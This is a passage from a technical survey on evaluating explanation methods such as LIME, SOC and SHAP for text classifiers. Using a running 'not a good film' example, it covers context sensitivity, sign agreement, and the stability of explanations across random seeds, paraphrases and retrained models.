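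Someone who asks for an explanation "in context" may want either the effect of "good" in this sentence, which is −0.2, or its average effect across the contexts in which people use it, which is probably positive.

The in-sentence effect is the natural choice for explaining a single prediction. For example, a reviewer who wants to know what would happen if she deleted "good" gets the wrong answer from an average. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, argue that methods that describe a model's average behaviour have limited value for explaining a specific prediction. Rawal and colleagues' principle of local contextualization, which allows the best explanation to differ between inputs, also supports using the in-sentence effect.

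Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019) argue for the average in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, using the phrase "not interesting" as an example. Removing "interesting" makes the text less negative, so a deletion method gives the word a negative score. That score correctly reflects the effect of the deletion, but it hides that the model combined a favourable word with a negation that reverses it. To show this, they measure the *surplus* of a phrase, which is the phrase's score minus the scores of its parts. The running example shows why the parts need scores that do not depend on each other. Deleting "not" and "good" together changes the probability from 0.1 to 0.6, so the pair has a score of −0.5 in every row below.

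| Score used for the single words | "not" | "good" | Surplus of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect in this sentence | −0.8 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Equal-weight fit or Shapley value | −0.55 | +0.05 | 0 |
| Effect with the other word absent | −0.3 | +0.3 | −0.5 |

Only the last row recovers the interaction. In-sentence effects give it the wrong sign because they count it twice, once for each word. Shapley values divide the whole −0.5 between the two words, so they leave no surplus.

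Jin and colleagues therefore require *context independence*: a phrase's score should stay the same when the words around it change. Their black-box method, Sampling and Occlusion (SOC), approximates this as follows:

1. Remove the *N* words next to the phrase *p*.
2. Fill the gap *K* times with words from a language model trained on the same kind of text. The new words have to fit both the phrase and the rest of the sentence.
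3. For each new text *x̂ₖ*, run the black box with the phrase in place and again with padding instead of it.
4. Average the differences:

*φ*(*p*) = (1/*K*) · Σ [ *s*(*x̂ₖ*) − *s*(*x̂ₖ* without *p*) ]

Here *s* is the model's score for the class before conversion to a probability. Jin and colleagues used *N* = 10 and *K* = 20.

Suppose, for simplicity, that *s* is the probability and that a share *q* of the sampled contexts for "good" contain "not". The score of "good" is then 0.3 − 0.5*q*. The same formula described the effect of neighbourhood size, but *q* now depends on how often "not" occurs near "good" in real text rather than on an arbitrary kernel width. At *q* = 0.1, "good" gets +0.25. If "good" also appears in a tenth of the contexts for "not", "not" gets −0.35 and the surplus is −0.4, which is fairly close to the true interaction.

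Jin and colleagues tested the word scores by correlating them with the coefficients of a linear model that ignores word order. They tested the phrase scores by correlating them with people's ratings of the same phrases. For a BERT classifier of film reviews, the correlations were:

| Method | Words | Phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Masking the word or phrase in its sentence | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| GradSHAP (a gradient-based form of SHAP) | 0.51 | 0.60 |
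| SOC | 0.63 | 0.66 |

The first column favours SOC by design. A linear model gives each word the same coefficient in every context, so the comparison penalises a method that correctly gives "good" a negative score after "not". The result shows that SOC is better at estimating a word's general effect, but it is not evidence against masking as a measure of the word's effect in a particular sentence. The second column measures plausibility, which is agreement with people. On an LSTM, an older type of network, SOC's lead over masking on words was much smaller (0.72 against 0.65), and averaging the effect of masking over training sentences that contain the word did as well as SOC (0.73).

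A word's effect in the sentence as written and its average effect across normal usage are both legitimate quantities, and an analyst should state which one a list of attributions contains. LIME's attributions measure neither, because they average over fragments of one sentence.

### Context that is far away

"Not" and "good" are two words apart, but in longer sentences the word that matters may be much further away. Poerner and colleagues tested this with LIMSSE, a variant of LIME for models sensitive to word order. LIMSSE draws 3,000 substrings of one to six consecutive words from the text instead of deleting scattered words. It then runs the classifier on each substring and fits a linear model to the outputs.

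In the first of two experiments, Poerner and colleagues shuffled the sentences of a test set and joined them ten at a time into *hybrid documents*. They checked whether the word with the highest attribution came from a text that belonged to the predicted class. The second experiment used networks that predict whether the next verb in a Wikipedia sentence is singular or plural. When the prediction was right, the word with the highest attribution should have been the verb's subject. In "the children in the green house who broke the big telescope", for example, the next verb is plural because its subject is "children", and "telescope" is a distraction.

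The table gives the range of accuracies over five networks for the hybrid documents and four for the verbs.

| Method | Hybrid restaurant and business reviews | Hybrid newsgroup posts | Subject of the verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMSSE | 0.91–0.94 | 0.83–0.89 | 0.62–0.67 |
| LRP | 0.84–0.92 | 0.79–0.89 | 0.86–0.91 |
| Deleting one word at a time | 0.61–0.87 | 0.54–0.82 | 0.79–0.81 |
| Always the last word before the verb | – | – | 0.66–0.67 |
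| Random word | 0.66–0.70 | 0.19–0.22 | 0.27 |

LIMSSE was among the best methods on hybrid documents, but on verbs it did no better than always choosing the last word. In one sentence it highlighted every singular noun, whatever the noun's role. Poerner and colleagues explain that LIMSSE cannot detect a dependency longer than its samples. For example, if "not" and "good" had five or more words between them, no six-word sample would contain both, and the samples would provide no evidence that "good" ever lowers the probability.

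Plain deletion, which is also a black-box method, found the subject about 80% of the time, so the failure does not extend to black-box methods in general. Deletion keeps the rest of the sentence in place, so it directly measures a word's effect within its sentence. It did worse on hybrid documents, where several sentences may support the same class and removing one word changes little.

Poerner and colleagues did not test ordinary LIME, whose samples can keep a distant subject and drop the nouns in between. LIME may therefore do better than LIMSSE on verbs. They also used small recurrent networks from before transformers became standard. The experiment shows that a local surrogate can miss long-range context if its neighbourhood excludes that context, but it does not measure how often this happens with LIME.

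### Interaction terms and larger units

The most direct remedy is to give the surrogate a term for each interaction. In the running example, one extra term of −0.5 for "not" and "good" together lets a reader work out both effects of "good", +0.3 alone and 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 after "not". The difficulty is the number of possible terms. For a review of 200 distinct words, they are:

| Terms | Number |
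|---|---|
| Single words | 200 |
| Pairs no more than ten positions apart | 1,945 |
| All pairs | 19,900 |
| All triples | 1,313,400 |

LIME's default of 5,000 samples is too small to estimate all the pairwise interactions without further assumptions. SPEX and ProxySPEX assume that only a few interactions matter. One could instead assume that words interact only with their neighbours. Jin and colleagues found some support for this. Their scores stopped improving once the replaced context was large enough, which they take to mean that distant words usually don't interact. Subject-verb agreement is an exception, and a surrogate limited to nearby pairs would miss it.

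Another option is to score phrases. A 200-word text contains 20,100 strings of consecutive words, but a grammatical tree that splits each phrase in two has only 399 nodes, counting the single words. SOC with 20 samples would need 40 runs of the black box for each node, or nearly 16,000 in total. In the resulting tree of scores, a reader can see the sentiment change where "not" joins the rest of the phrase.

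*Generating Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Deep Transformers in Financial Text Classification* (2020) uses a rule that requires less computation. In "the deal is not closing currently", the method removes "not closing" as one unit and assigns the resulting score to "closing". It also averages over documents that contain the same phrase, in case other evidence in one document hides the effect. Without the averaging, the rule gives "good" a score of −0.5 in the running example. The sign is right, but the score is two and a half times the word's own effect because it includes the contribution of "not".

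*ContextCite* (2024), a method for finding which parts of a supplied text a language model relied on for its answer, uses still larger units, mainly whole sentences. A version that scores single words also worked, but it may need more perturbations, possibly because an answer can depend on many words at once. Scoring whole sentences avoids the problem with "not" and "good" because it never separates them, but it doesn't show which words matter.

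In *Beyond Attribution*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) replace words with concepts. Their framework, UnCLE, extracts a few concepts from a text, such as the topics a film critic would notice, and has a large language model rewrite the text so that each concept is present or absent. LIME then fits its weights to the concepts. In tests on text and images, the rewritten inputs met the stated requirements 96.8% of the time on average, and UnCLE improved the fidelity of LIME, KernelSHAP, Anchors and LORE by an average of 56.8%. A concept such as "criticises the acting" already includes any negation in the wording. But if the concept is close to the label, such as "dislikes the film", the explanation mostly repeats the prediction. It also cannot show that a classifier misreads "not".

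### Letting the context choose the weights

A model can also have simple weights that change with the context. *Contextual Explanation Networks* (Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing, 2017) presents models of this kind, which need no surrogate because their weights serve as the explanation. In one task, the model predicts whether a household is poor. A neural network takes a satellite image of the area (the context, *c*) and produces the weights *θ* of a linear model, which then predicts poverty (*Y*) from survey answers (the attributes, *x*). The same survey answer can therefore have different weights in cities and in the countryside.

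Such a model can go wrong if the context already reveals the answer. The network may then learn one set of weights that always gives "poor" and another that always gives "not poor", and choose between them from the image alone. The weights look like reasons, but the survey answers play no part in the prediction. Al-Shedivat and colleagues therefore hold that an explanation is meaningful only if two conditions are met: the model is accurate, and the entropy *H*(*Y* | *θ*) is high, meaning that one cannot guess the answer from the weights alone. If the expected accuracy is at least 1 − *ε* and the entropy is at least *δ*, they prove that

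accuracy with the attributes − accuracy without them ≥ (*δ* − 1)/log|*Y*| − *ε*

where |*Y*| is the number of classes. With entropy in bits, *δ* cannot exceed 1 when there are two classes, so the right-hand side is never positive and the bound guarantees nothing for an ordinary sentiment classifier. With four classes it can reach 0.5 − *ε*. The condition itself still makes sense for two classes. If both answers are equally likely given the weights, guessing from the weights is right half the time, and any accuracy above that has to come from the attributes.

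In the running example, suppose the context is the presence or absence of "not", and "good" is the only attribute. The model for sentences with "not" is 0.3 − 0.2 · ["good"], and the model for sentences without it is 0.6 + 0.3 · ["good"]. The explanation of "not a good film" now gives "good" its correct in-sentence effect of −0.2. But if *Y* is the predicted label, the entropy is zero, because every version with "not" is "negative" and every version without it is "positive". The explanation is therefore spurious by Al-Shedivat and colleagues' condition, because the weight of "good" correctly describes a change in probability that never changes the label. An explanation can thus be sensitive to context without identifying what determines the prediction.

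### Scores for context sensitivity

Few researchers have proposed ways to score context sensitivity in explanations of text classifiers, and no established score for LIME appears to cover both context and conclusiveness. In their 2025 survey of LIME, Knab and colleagues list "context" as a criterion, but they mean how well an explanation suits the user's needs and situation. They also observe that authors tend to choose metrics that confirm their own contributions. Recent applied work still relies on deletion scores. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026), for instance, measures faithfulness by comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

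One way to bring in context is to have people judge the explanation with the full text in front of them. The coding instructions in *Finding a Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2024), a study of harmful prompts for image generators, tell annotators to look at LIME's ten highest-scored words and count how many have the right class in the context of the whole text. The score is

(words with the right class in context) / (words scored)

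and an explanation is "poor" below 50%, "fair" from 50% to below 80%, and "high" from 80%. For the equal-weight fit, an annotator would probably accept "not" as negative and reject "good" as positive, since it is part of a complaint. That makes one out of two, or "fair". Deletion scores ignore such a sign error if they rank words by size, so the rubric adds something. However, it tests the annotator's reading of the sentence. If the classifier ignored negation and treated "good" as praise everywhere, a positive attribution would be faithful and the annotator would still reject it.

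Silva, Sbrana and colleagues (2023), in *Developing and Assessing a Human-Understandable Metric for Evaluating Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations*, designed a score specifically for LIME. It starts from the in-sentence effect:

*grade*(*w*) = *P*(sentence) − *P*(sentence without *w*)

where *P* is the probability of the correct class. They average each word's grades over a corpus, rescale the averages to run from 0 to 1, and call the bottom half "insufficient", the next quarter "good" and the top quarter "excellent". An explanation gets the grade of LIME's top word, or the average for its top two.

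Averaging the grades removes the context again. Suppose "good" occurs in nine sentences like "a good film" and one like "not a good film". Its grade is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 in each of the first nine and 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 in the tenth, where the correct class is "negative". The average is 0.29 before rescaling, so an explanation that names "good" gets the same credit in either kind of sentence. The average also combines a push towards "positive" with a push towards "negative", because both support the correct class.

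Silva and colleagues tested the score on a neural network that classified Portuguese shop reviews and English film reviews. They compared the score with grades based on the coefficients of a logistic regression. When they used only LIME's top word, the score agreed with the regression-based grade on 98% of the explanations graded "excellent". With the top two words, it agreed on 80% of those graded "good". Like Jin and colleagues' linear model, a logistic regression has one coefficient per word, so this agreement shows that the score captures a word's general polarity. The score also agreed with ratings from 200 crowdworkers on 82 to 94% of single-word explanations, but agreement was poor for two-word explanations rated "good" or "excellent".

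Other proposals measure how much attributions vary. *Assessing Word Importance Using Models Trained for Semantic Tasks* (2023) takes the frequent words in a dataset and computes

*gap*(*w*) = highest score of *w* − lowest score of *w*

over all the sentences in which the word occurs. The largest gaps were around 0.5 for a model that detects paraphrases and close to 1 for one that judges whether one sentence follows from another, so the scores clearly depended on context. For "good" in the running example, the deletion effects are +0.3 in "a good film" and −0.2 in "not a good film", a gap of 0.5. The equal-weight fits for the two sentences give +0.3 and +0.05, a gap of only 0.25. That comparison is informative, but the gap alone is not, because random attributions would also vary a great deal.

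Mersha, Yigezu and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework with Novel Metrics for Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI*, look at variation between classes. Their *contrastivity* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

*KL* = Σ *P*(*i*) · log( *P*(*i*)/*Q*(*i*) )

where *P*(*i*) and *Q*(*i*) are the importance of word *i* for two different classes. In experiments with five transformers on film reviews and tweets, LRP did best on this measure, while LIME scored well across the framework's four measures overall. The formula needs importances that are not negative and add up to 1, and with two classes the result depends on how one obtains them. In the equal-weight fit, the attributions for "negative" are those for "positive" with the signs reversed. If one takes absolute values, *P* and *Q* are identical and the divergence is zero. If one keeps only the positive attributions, "good" has all the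 importance for "positive" and "not" has all of it for "negative", so the divergence is infinite. The second result would even reward the surrogate for the wrong sign of "good".

*Beyond Word Importance* (2018) tests whether a method recognises a phrase whose sentiment differs from that of the review around it. The test uses reviews whose phrases people have labelled, and selects phrases that have the opposite label to the review and make up between one and two thirds of it. A good method should score the positive phrases mostly positive and the negative ones mostly negative. The paper's method, contextual decomposition, separated the two groups clearly, while earlier methods did so poorly. "Good film" would qualify as a positive phrase in "not a good film". Deleting it leaves "not a", which the classifier rates at 0.3, so the phrase's in-sentence effect is −0.2. The test therefore rewards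 answers to the general question and counts a faithful answer to the in-sentence question as an error.

### Checking the sign

The proposal closest to the in-sentence question is the *faithfulness violation test*, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, developed for networks with attention. They argue that a faithful attribution needs the right sign as well as the right size. The test takes the word *x*\* with the largest absolute attribution *w* and measures how the probability of the predicted class changes without it:

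Δ*C* = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *x*\*)

If *w* and Δ*C* have opposite signs, the explanation counts as a violation. To reduce the influence of broken text, Liu and colleagues averaged the results over three ways of removing a word: deleting it, replacing it with a mask, and blocking the network's attention to it.

They applied the test to nine explanation methods, not including LIME, on nine datasets, seven with only text and two with questions about images. Every method had violations. Integrated Gradients had a violation rate of 4% on one network and 23% on another. Plain attention weights, which are never negative, failed the test on 31% of Yelp reviews, and multiplying them by their gradients reduced this to 2%. Multiplying by the absolute value of the gradient, which still gives no negative weights, reduced the rate to 15%, so part of the improvement came from choosing a better top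 word.

The test adds information that deletion scores lack. Liu and colleagues grouped explanations by how often they violated the test and found that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and two similar scores were almost the same in every group. They attribute this to the scores removing many words at once, which can hide a sign error in the top word.

But checking only the top word is not enough in the running example. The top word is "not", with an attribution of +0.55 for "negative", and Δ*C* is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The signs match, so the equal-weight fit passes. For "good", the attribution for "negative" is −0.05 and Δ*C* is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. These signs differ, which would be a violation if the test went beyond the top word.

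The expected direction of a word's effect has to come from the black box's response to each sentence, because a word's usual sentiment can be reversed by its context. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), which studies features inside a language model, instead sets the direction in advance. It takes sentences with exactly one word from a list of positive and negative words and builds pairs by deleting only that word. Deleting a positive word should make the model's output less positive. Requiring exactly one listed word keeps a second sentiment word from sustaining the output, but it does not exclude negation. If "not" is absent from the list, "not a good film" qualifies, and deleting "good" makes the output more positive.

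### A minimal test

The violation test extends easily to every word in the list. Delete each word from the original text in turn, ignore words that change the probability by less than some threshold, such as 0.05, and compute

*sign agreement* = (words whose attribution and deletion effect have the same sign) / (words tested)

Measuring the deletion effects for a text of *d* words takes *d* + 1 runs of the black box, far fewer than LIME uses. An evaluation can also include the average difference between the attributions and the deletion effects. In "not a good film", only "not" and "good" pass the threshold, with effects of −0.8 and −0.2 on the probability of "positive".

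| Attributions | "not" | "good" | Sign agreement | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight fit or KernelSHAP | −0.55 | +0.05 | 1 of 2 | 0.25 |
| LIME's defaults | −0.62 | −0.02 | 2 of 2 | 0.18 |
| Narrow neighbourhood | −0.75 | −0.15 | 2 of 2 | 0.05 |
| SOC, with the other word in a tenth of contexts | −0.35 | +0.25 | 1 of 2 | 0.45 |

With its default settings, LIME gets the sign right, but its value of −0.02 for "good" badly understates the word's effect, so the size of the error matters too. SOC ranks last because it measures the effects of words in general. Its low score would be a fault only if someone presented its numbers as effects in this sentence.

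A list of single-deletion effects automatically gets a perfect score on this test, with full sign agreement and no error. Someone who only wants to know what each word does in the sentence as written may have no good reason to fit a surrogate. A surrogate is useful for predicting what happens when several words change, because single-deletion effects are poor predictors of this when words interact. The test is therefore better as a check on a surrogate than as a target for designing one.

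Like other single-word deletion scores, it also misses redundant evidence, because the threshold excludes words whose removal changes nothing. Deleting pairs of words as well would reveal some of these words. Broken grammar is less of a concern than for other deletion scores, since Pham and colleagues found that removing one word does little damage. Replacing a word can serve as a second check. If "not a bad film" has a probability of 0.8, replacing "good" with "bad" raises the output by 0.7, which confirms that "good" counts against "positive" here.

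The results of a context-sensitivity test depend on which sentences it uses. In plain sentences such as "a good film", a word affects the prediction in the same direction as it does in general, so a fixed list of positive and negative words could score highly without any sensitivity to context. An evaluation should therefore include such a list as a baseline and report results for sentences with negation or contrast separately.

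Sign agreement does not measure conclusiveness. An explanation containing only "not" has perfect sign agreement and, as an anchor, a precision of 1 under deletion, but it leaves out the effect of "good". Adding "good" with an attribution of +0.05 leaves the precision at 1 and halves the sign agreement. A combined score would hide which of these had changed, so an analyst who wants an explanation to be both conclusive and right in context should report the two scores separately.

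## Whether the explanation stays the same when it should (stability)

*Stability* is whether two explanations agree when they should, which depends on what changed between them. If an analyst reruns LIME with a new random seed, the text and the black box are the same, so the explanation should stay the same too. If someone rewords the text without changing its meaning, the explanation should stay the same only if the black box treats both wordings alike. If developers retrain the classifier, the explanation may have to change, because the new classifier can reach the same prediction for different reasons.

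### A new random seed

LIME draws its perturbations at random, so its attributions vary from run to run. Suppose an analyst fits the surrogate for "not a good film" to *N* random samples, with all sixteen versions equally likely and equally weighted. The surrogate's error is 0.125 in every case, and a zero-or-one variable that is 1 half the time has a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error of a weight, which is its typical deviation between runs, is therefore about

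*SE* = 0.125 / (0.5 · √*N*) = 0.25/√*N*

| Samples | Standard error | Chance that "good" gets a negative weight |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.05 | 16% |
| 100 | 0.025 | 2% |
| 400 | 0.0125 | 0.003% |
| 5,000 | 0.0035 | practically 0 |

With 25 samples, the weight of +0.05 for "good" comes out negative in about one run in six, but with 5,000 samples this almost never happens. The weight of "not" is eleven standard errors from zero even with 25 samples, so the random seed matters mainly for words with small weights. A weight of 0.02 needs about six times as many samples as a weight of 0.05 for the same certainty about its sign.

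More samples make the runs agree, but the explanation still gives "good" a positive weight, even though the word lowers the probability in this sentence. Fixing the random seed is worse, because it makes the output reproducible without reducing the sampling noise.

Amparore and colleagues' LEAF toolkit includes a measure of this kind of stability, called *reiteration similarity*. The analyst explains the same input *R* times and notes the set *S* of *K* features that each run selects. The score is the average Jaccard similarity over all pairs of runs:

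*reiteration similarity* = average of |*Sₐ* ∩ *S_b*| / |*Sₐ* ∪ *S_b*|

In the running example with 25 samples and *K* = 2, every run selects "not". The second word is "good" in only about half of the runs, because the noise in the weights of "a" and "film" is as large as the weight of "good". Two runs select the same pair 37% of the time and otherwise share one of the three words they select between them, so the score is about 0.58. With *K* = 4, every run selects all four words and the score is 1, even though "good" still changes sign in one run in six. The measure ignores the weights, as Amparore and colleagues acknowledge. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* instead averages Spearman's rank correlation over pairs of runs, which detects changes in order but gives unimportant features as much influence as important ones.

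Amparore and colleagues ran LIME and SHAP 50 times on each of 100 inputs from four tabular datasets. Neural networks and support vector machines were the hardest models to explain consistently. SHAP was perfectly stable on the dataset with ten features, where its software can try every combination of features. With more than eleven features, the software samples combinations by default, and SHAP's explanations varied too on the other three datasets. They conclude that SHAP is not generally more stable than LIME. Most texts have more than eleven words, so SHAP's advantage on data with few features rarely applies to text.

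### GLIME's remedy

Tan and colleagues attribute LIME's variation between seeds to the tiny weights that a narrow kernel gives most samples. Their method, GLIME, avoids these weights by building the kernel into the sampling. In their tests on images, LIME's 20 highest-ranked regions had an average Jaccard similarity of only about 0.4 across ten seeds, even with more than 2,000 samples. Removing the kernel made LIME clearly more stable at narrow widths, while removing the penalty helped only a little. The table gives GLIME's Jaccard similarity for the top 20 regions. The chance of keeping each region is calculated from the formula for the kernel width.

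| Kernel width | Chance of keeping a region | 128 samples | 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.9999999 | 0.952 | 0.998 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.596 | 0.772 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.533 | 0.725 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.493 | 0.661 |

The near-perfect scores in the first row are suspicious. According to the formula, 1,024 samples of an image with 40 regions would almost always be 1,024 copies of the original image. Identical copies give a regression no way to separate the effects of the regions, so the top 20 would depend on how the software breaks ties, and every seed would give the same meaningless list. The code may sample differently, since Tan and colleagues also report better fidelity for GLIME than for LIME at this width. The results for the wider kernels are more convincing. GLIME still needed fewer samples than LIME there, but its explanations varied considerably.

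GLIME was also more stable than LIME on 100 film reviews, especially with narrow kernels. However, the weights are less of a problem in LIME's text software. By default, it gives a sample missing half the words a weight of about 0.5, whereas the version that Tan and colleagues analyse gives it a weight of almost zero. Analysts who use this software may gain more from extra samples than from a new sampling scheme.

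### A paraphrase

Any test with paraphrases has to allow for how much LIME's explanations vary when the text is unchanged. Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, first measured this variation. They explained three transformers' predictions using 1,000 to 7,000 samples and compared these explanations with those from the default 5,000. The average similarity was 82% for tweets of about 11 words, 84% for descriptions of medical symptoms of about 29 words, and 71.5% for film reviews of about 230 words. They point out that an earlier study of paraphrases used only 500 samples, and so overestimated the effect of rewording.

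They then searched for rewordings that change the explanation as much as possible. Their program replaces words with near-synonyms and keeps the replacements that make the new explanation least like the old one. It replaces only words that matter little to the classifier, since replacing the most important ones would change the explanation trivially. The new text must keep the same predicted class and stay close in meaning to the original. The program may change only about a tenth of the words, though the limit is at least three in short texts.

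The table shows the share of the top words that stayed at the top for a BERT classifier. Burger and colleagues used the top five words for film reviews, the top three for symptoms and the top two for tweets.

| Texts | LIME rerun on the same text | Random replacements | Searched replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Symptoms | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Tweets | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

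For film reviews, simply rerunning LIME removed 17% of the top words from the list, and the search raised this to 28%, so more than half of the apparent effect is ordinary sampling noise. The search changed the order of the words more than it changed which words were on the list. In film reviews, the top words moved about twice as far in the ranking as they did in a rerun. In one description of symptoms, replacing "gets" with "becomes" and "regularly" with "consistently" moved "joint", from "joint pain", from third place to eleventh without changing the diagnosis, so a doctor who read only the first few words of the explanation would miss that symptom.

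These are the worst cases a search could find, so they do not show how often an ordinary rewording has such an effect. The rewordings are also not always good paraphrases. A language model scored the altered symptom descriptions as much less natural than the originals, and in a later example "pain relievers" became "agony relievers". A classifier's output might reasonably differ for such text.

### How similar are two explanations?

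The results also depend on how one measures the similarity of two lists. *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates* (Burger, Walter and Le, 2024) gives an example in which "lot" became "lots" and "vomit" became "puked" in a complaint about heartburn. The similarity of the explanations before and after the change ranged from 0.10 to 0.90, depending on the measure.

The measure that guided the 2023 search was *rank-biased overlap* (RBO), which gives more weight to agreement near the top. For two lists of *n* words it is

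*RBO* = *pⁿ* · *Aₙ* + (1 − *p*) · Σ *p*^(*d*−1) · *A_d*, for *d* from 1 to *n*

where *A_d* is the share of the top *d* words that the lists have in common. The smaller *p* is, the more the first few places count. Suppose one run ranks the words of the running example as "not", "good", "a", "film", and another as "not", "a", "good", "film". The RBO at *p* = 0.5 is 0.88. The Jaccard similarity is 1 for the full lists but only 0.33 for the top two words.

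In the 2024 study, an attack on an explanation succeeded if it pushed the similarity below a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 50%, between 2% and 100% of attacks on the symptom descriptions succeeded, depending on the similarity measure, although the classifier and the explanation method stayed the same. The measure that gave 100% was what Burger and colleagues call Kendall's tau. The usual version counts pairs of words whose order is reversed, but their formula counts the positions at which the two lists have different words. Inserting one word at the top shifts all the others and can reduce the similarity to zero, which helps explain why every attack succeeded under this measure.

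A follow-up paper, *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (Burger, Walter and colleagues, 2025), addressed another way that measures exaggerate how much an explanation has changed. If "vomit" is replaced with "puked" in the text, the explanation can no longer contain "vomit", and an ordinary measure treats this as one reason disappearing and another appearing. The paper's revised measures give partial credit when a word's replacement is a near-synonym. The table shows the share of attacks on the symptom descriptions that succeeded at the 50% threshold, before and after the revision.

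| Measure | Ordinary | With credit for synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatched positions ("Kendall") | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Jaccard | 0.98 | 0.08 |
| Spearman's footrule (total change in rank) | 0.92 | 0 |
| RBO, *p* = 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| RBO, *p* = 0.9 | 0.08 | 0 |

For tweets, the Jaccard figure fell from 0.88 to 0. Nearly all the fragility found with the Jaccard measure therefore came from how it treats replaced words. The drop is probably somewhat too large, because Burger and colleagues rescored attacks designed to beat the ordinary measures, and a search aimed at the revised measures might have found others. The revised measures also use word embeddings to identify synonyms, and embeddings often place "good" close to "bad", so the measures could miss a change that matters.

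### Did the method change, or the model?

In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) object to the whole approach. A model may really use different words to classify two similar texts, so different attributions are not necessarily the fault of the explanation method, though researchers usually blame it. Requiring the same predicted class does little to rule this out, because with two classes, a model that reasoned completely at random would still give both texts the same label half the time.

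To show that this happens, Ju and colleagues built a classifier whose first part selects about 20% of the words in a film review sentence and whose second part sees only those words. The selected words are therefore known without any explanation method. They then searched for synonym replacements that changed the selection but not the predicted class. Replacing 10% of the words was enough to make the classifier select entirely different words in 31.8% of the sentences, even counting synonyms as the same. Replacing 20% raised this to 50.5%. A faithful explanation of these predictions would have to change completely, and a stability score would count that as a failure. Their classifier is unusual, and these too are worst cases, so the experiment shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is. They suggest testing stability on models trained to resist such attacks and leaving out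 predictions with low confidence.

LIME's weights depend only on the black box's outputs for the perturbations, so with enough samples, two wordings with the same number of distinct words can get different weights only if the black box gives different outputs for some of the corresponding perturbations. The difference in weights then reflects the black box, but possibly only its behaviour on fragments such as "not a". To check this, an analyst can delete each word in turn from both wordings. If the effects of these deletions match but LIME's weights do not, the change comes from deleting several words at once and is weak evidence of how the black box treats the sentences as written.

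Rewording can also change the list of features. In a tweet from the 2023 study, the search replaced "think" with "thinking", which already occurred elsewhere in the tweet. "Thinking" rose from fifth place to first. The version of LIME in that study removes all occurrences of a word together, so the weight of "thinking" now covered both occurrences.

### A retrained model

In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (March 2026), Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert measured how much the randomness in training a neural network affects explanations. For each dataset, they fine-tuned the same transformer 200 times, varying the order of the training texts, the starting values of the final layer and the neurons randomly switched off during training. They kept models whose accuracy did not differ significantly and texts on which all the models agreed.

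They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a prediction back through the network, rather than a surrogate. The method is deterministic, so any variation comes from the models and not from sampling. With *eᵢ* as model *i*'s attributions for a text and *m* models, the stability score is

*stability* = (1/*m*) · Σ correlation( *eᵢ*, average of the other models' attributions )

Loncour and colleagues compared three influences on this score:

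- **Context** had the smallest effect. In ten-word sentences that differed only in containing "John" or "James", the explanations were almost identical across models. Shuffling the words of the sentences lowered the score slightly.
- **Class** had a medium effect. When a random word replaced "James", the models could recognise the second class only by the absence of "John". The score for that class fell to about 0.7.
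- **Task** had the largest effect. Loncour and colleagues compared sorting abstracts into astrophysics and mathematics with sorting French press articles into information and opinion. They attribute the difference to the more distinctive vocabulary of the abstracts, but the two tasks also differ in language and text length.

The class result probably applies to surrogates too. Attributions score only the words present in a text, so when a prediction depends on a word being absent, there is no obvious word on which the models' attributions should agree. A surrogate that only deletes words has the same limitation.

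Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, compared how different sources of randomness in training affect explanations for tables and images. They trained 100 networks for each setting and compared the top features of pairs that were about equally accurate and gave an input the same label. On tables, varying the starting weights generally reduced the overlap in top features more than varying the data order or which neurons were switched off. The effects differed less on images. One of their four explanation methods covers parts of the input and records the change in output, much as deletion does with text, so the finding is not limited to methods that look inside the network. They caution that different attributions do not conclusively prove that the mechanisms differ.

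Variation between retrained models is useful information for a developer, because reasons that depend on the training seed describe one model and not the task. But this variation is no reason to prefer an explanation method that hides it. Suppose developers retrain the classifier in the running example, and the only change is that the probability falls from 0.3 to 0.05 for all four versions that contain "not" but lack "good", such as "not a film". Every version keeps its label, but "good" now raises the probability in "not a good film" by 0.05 instead of lowering it by 0.2. A correct explanation therefore has to change sign.

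A measure that rewards sameness would penalise that change. It would give a perfect score to a fixed dictionary of positive and negative words, which never varies with the seed or the model and explains neither classifier. Such a dictionary conflicts with Rawal and colleagues' principle of model relativism, which allows the best explanation to differ between models. A fairer test compares the change in each attribution with the change in the word's effect. The effect of "good" in the sentence rises by 0.25, but its attribution in the equal-weight fit rises only half as much, from +0.05 to +0.175, so the surrogate changes too little.

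## Whether readers can use the explanation

A fixed dictionary of positive and negative words would convince many readers, because its words look like good reasons for a sentiment label. People who call an explanation "meaningful" may mean any of three properties, and each needs its own measure.

- *Plausibility* is agreement with what people consider good reasons. Researchers ask people to mark the words that justify a label, then compare them with the words the explanation highlights. Precision is the share of highlighted words that people marked, recall is the share of marked words that the explanation highlights, and the score is *F1* = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).
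- *Understanding* means that readers take from the display what its designer meant to show. If two words have the same attribution, and so the same colour, readers should rate them as equally important to the model. A systematic difference between the ratings is a misreading.
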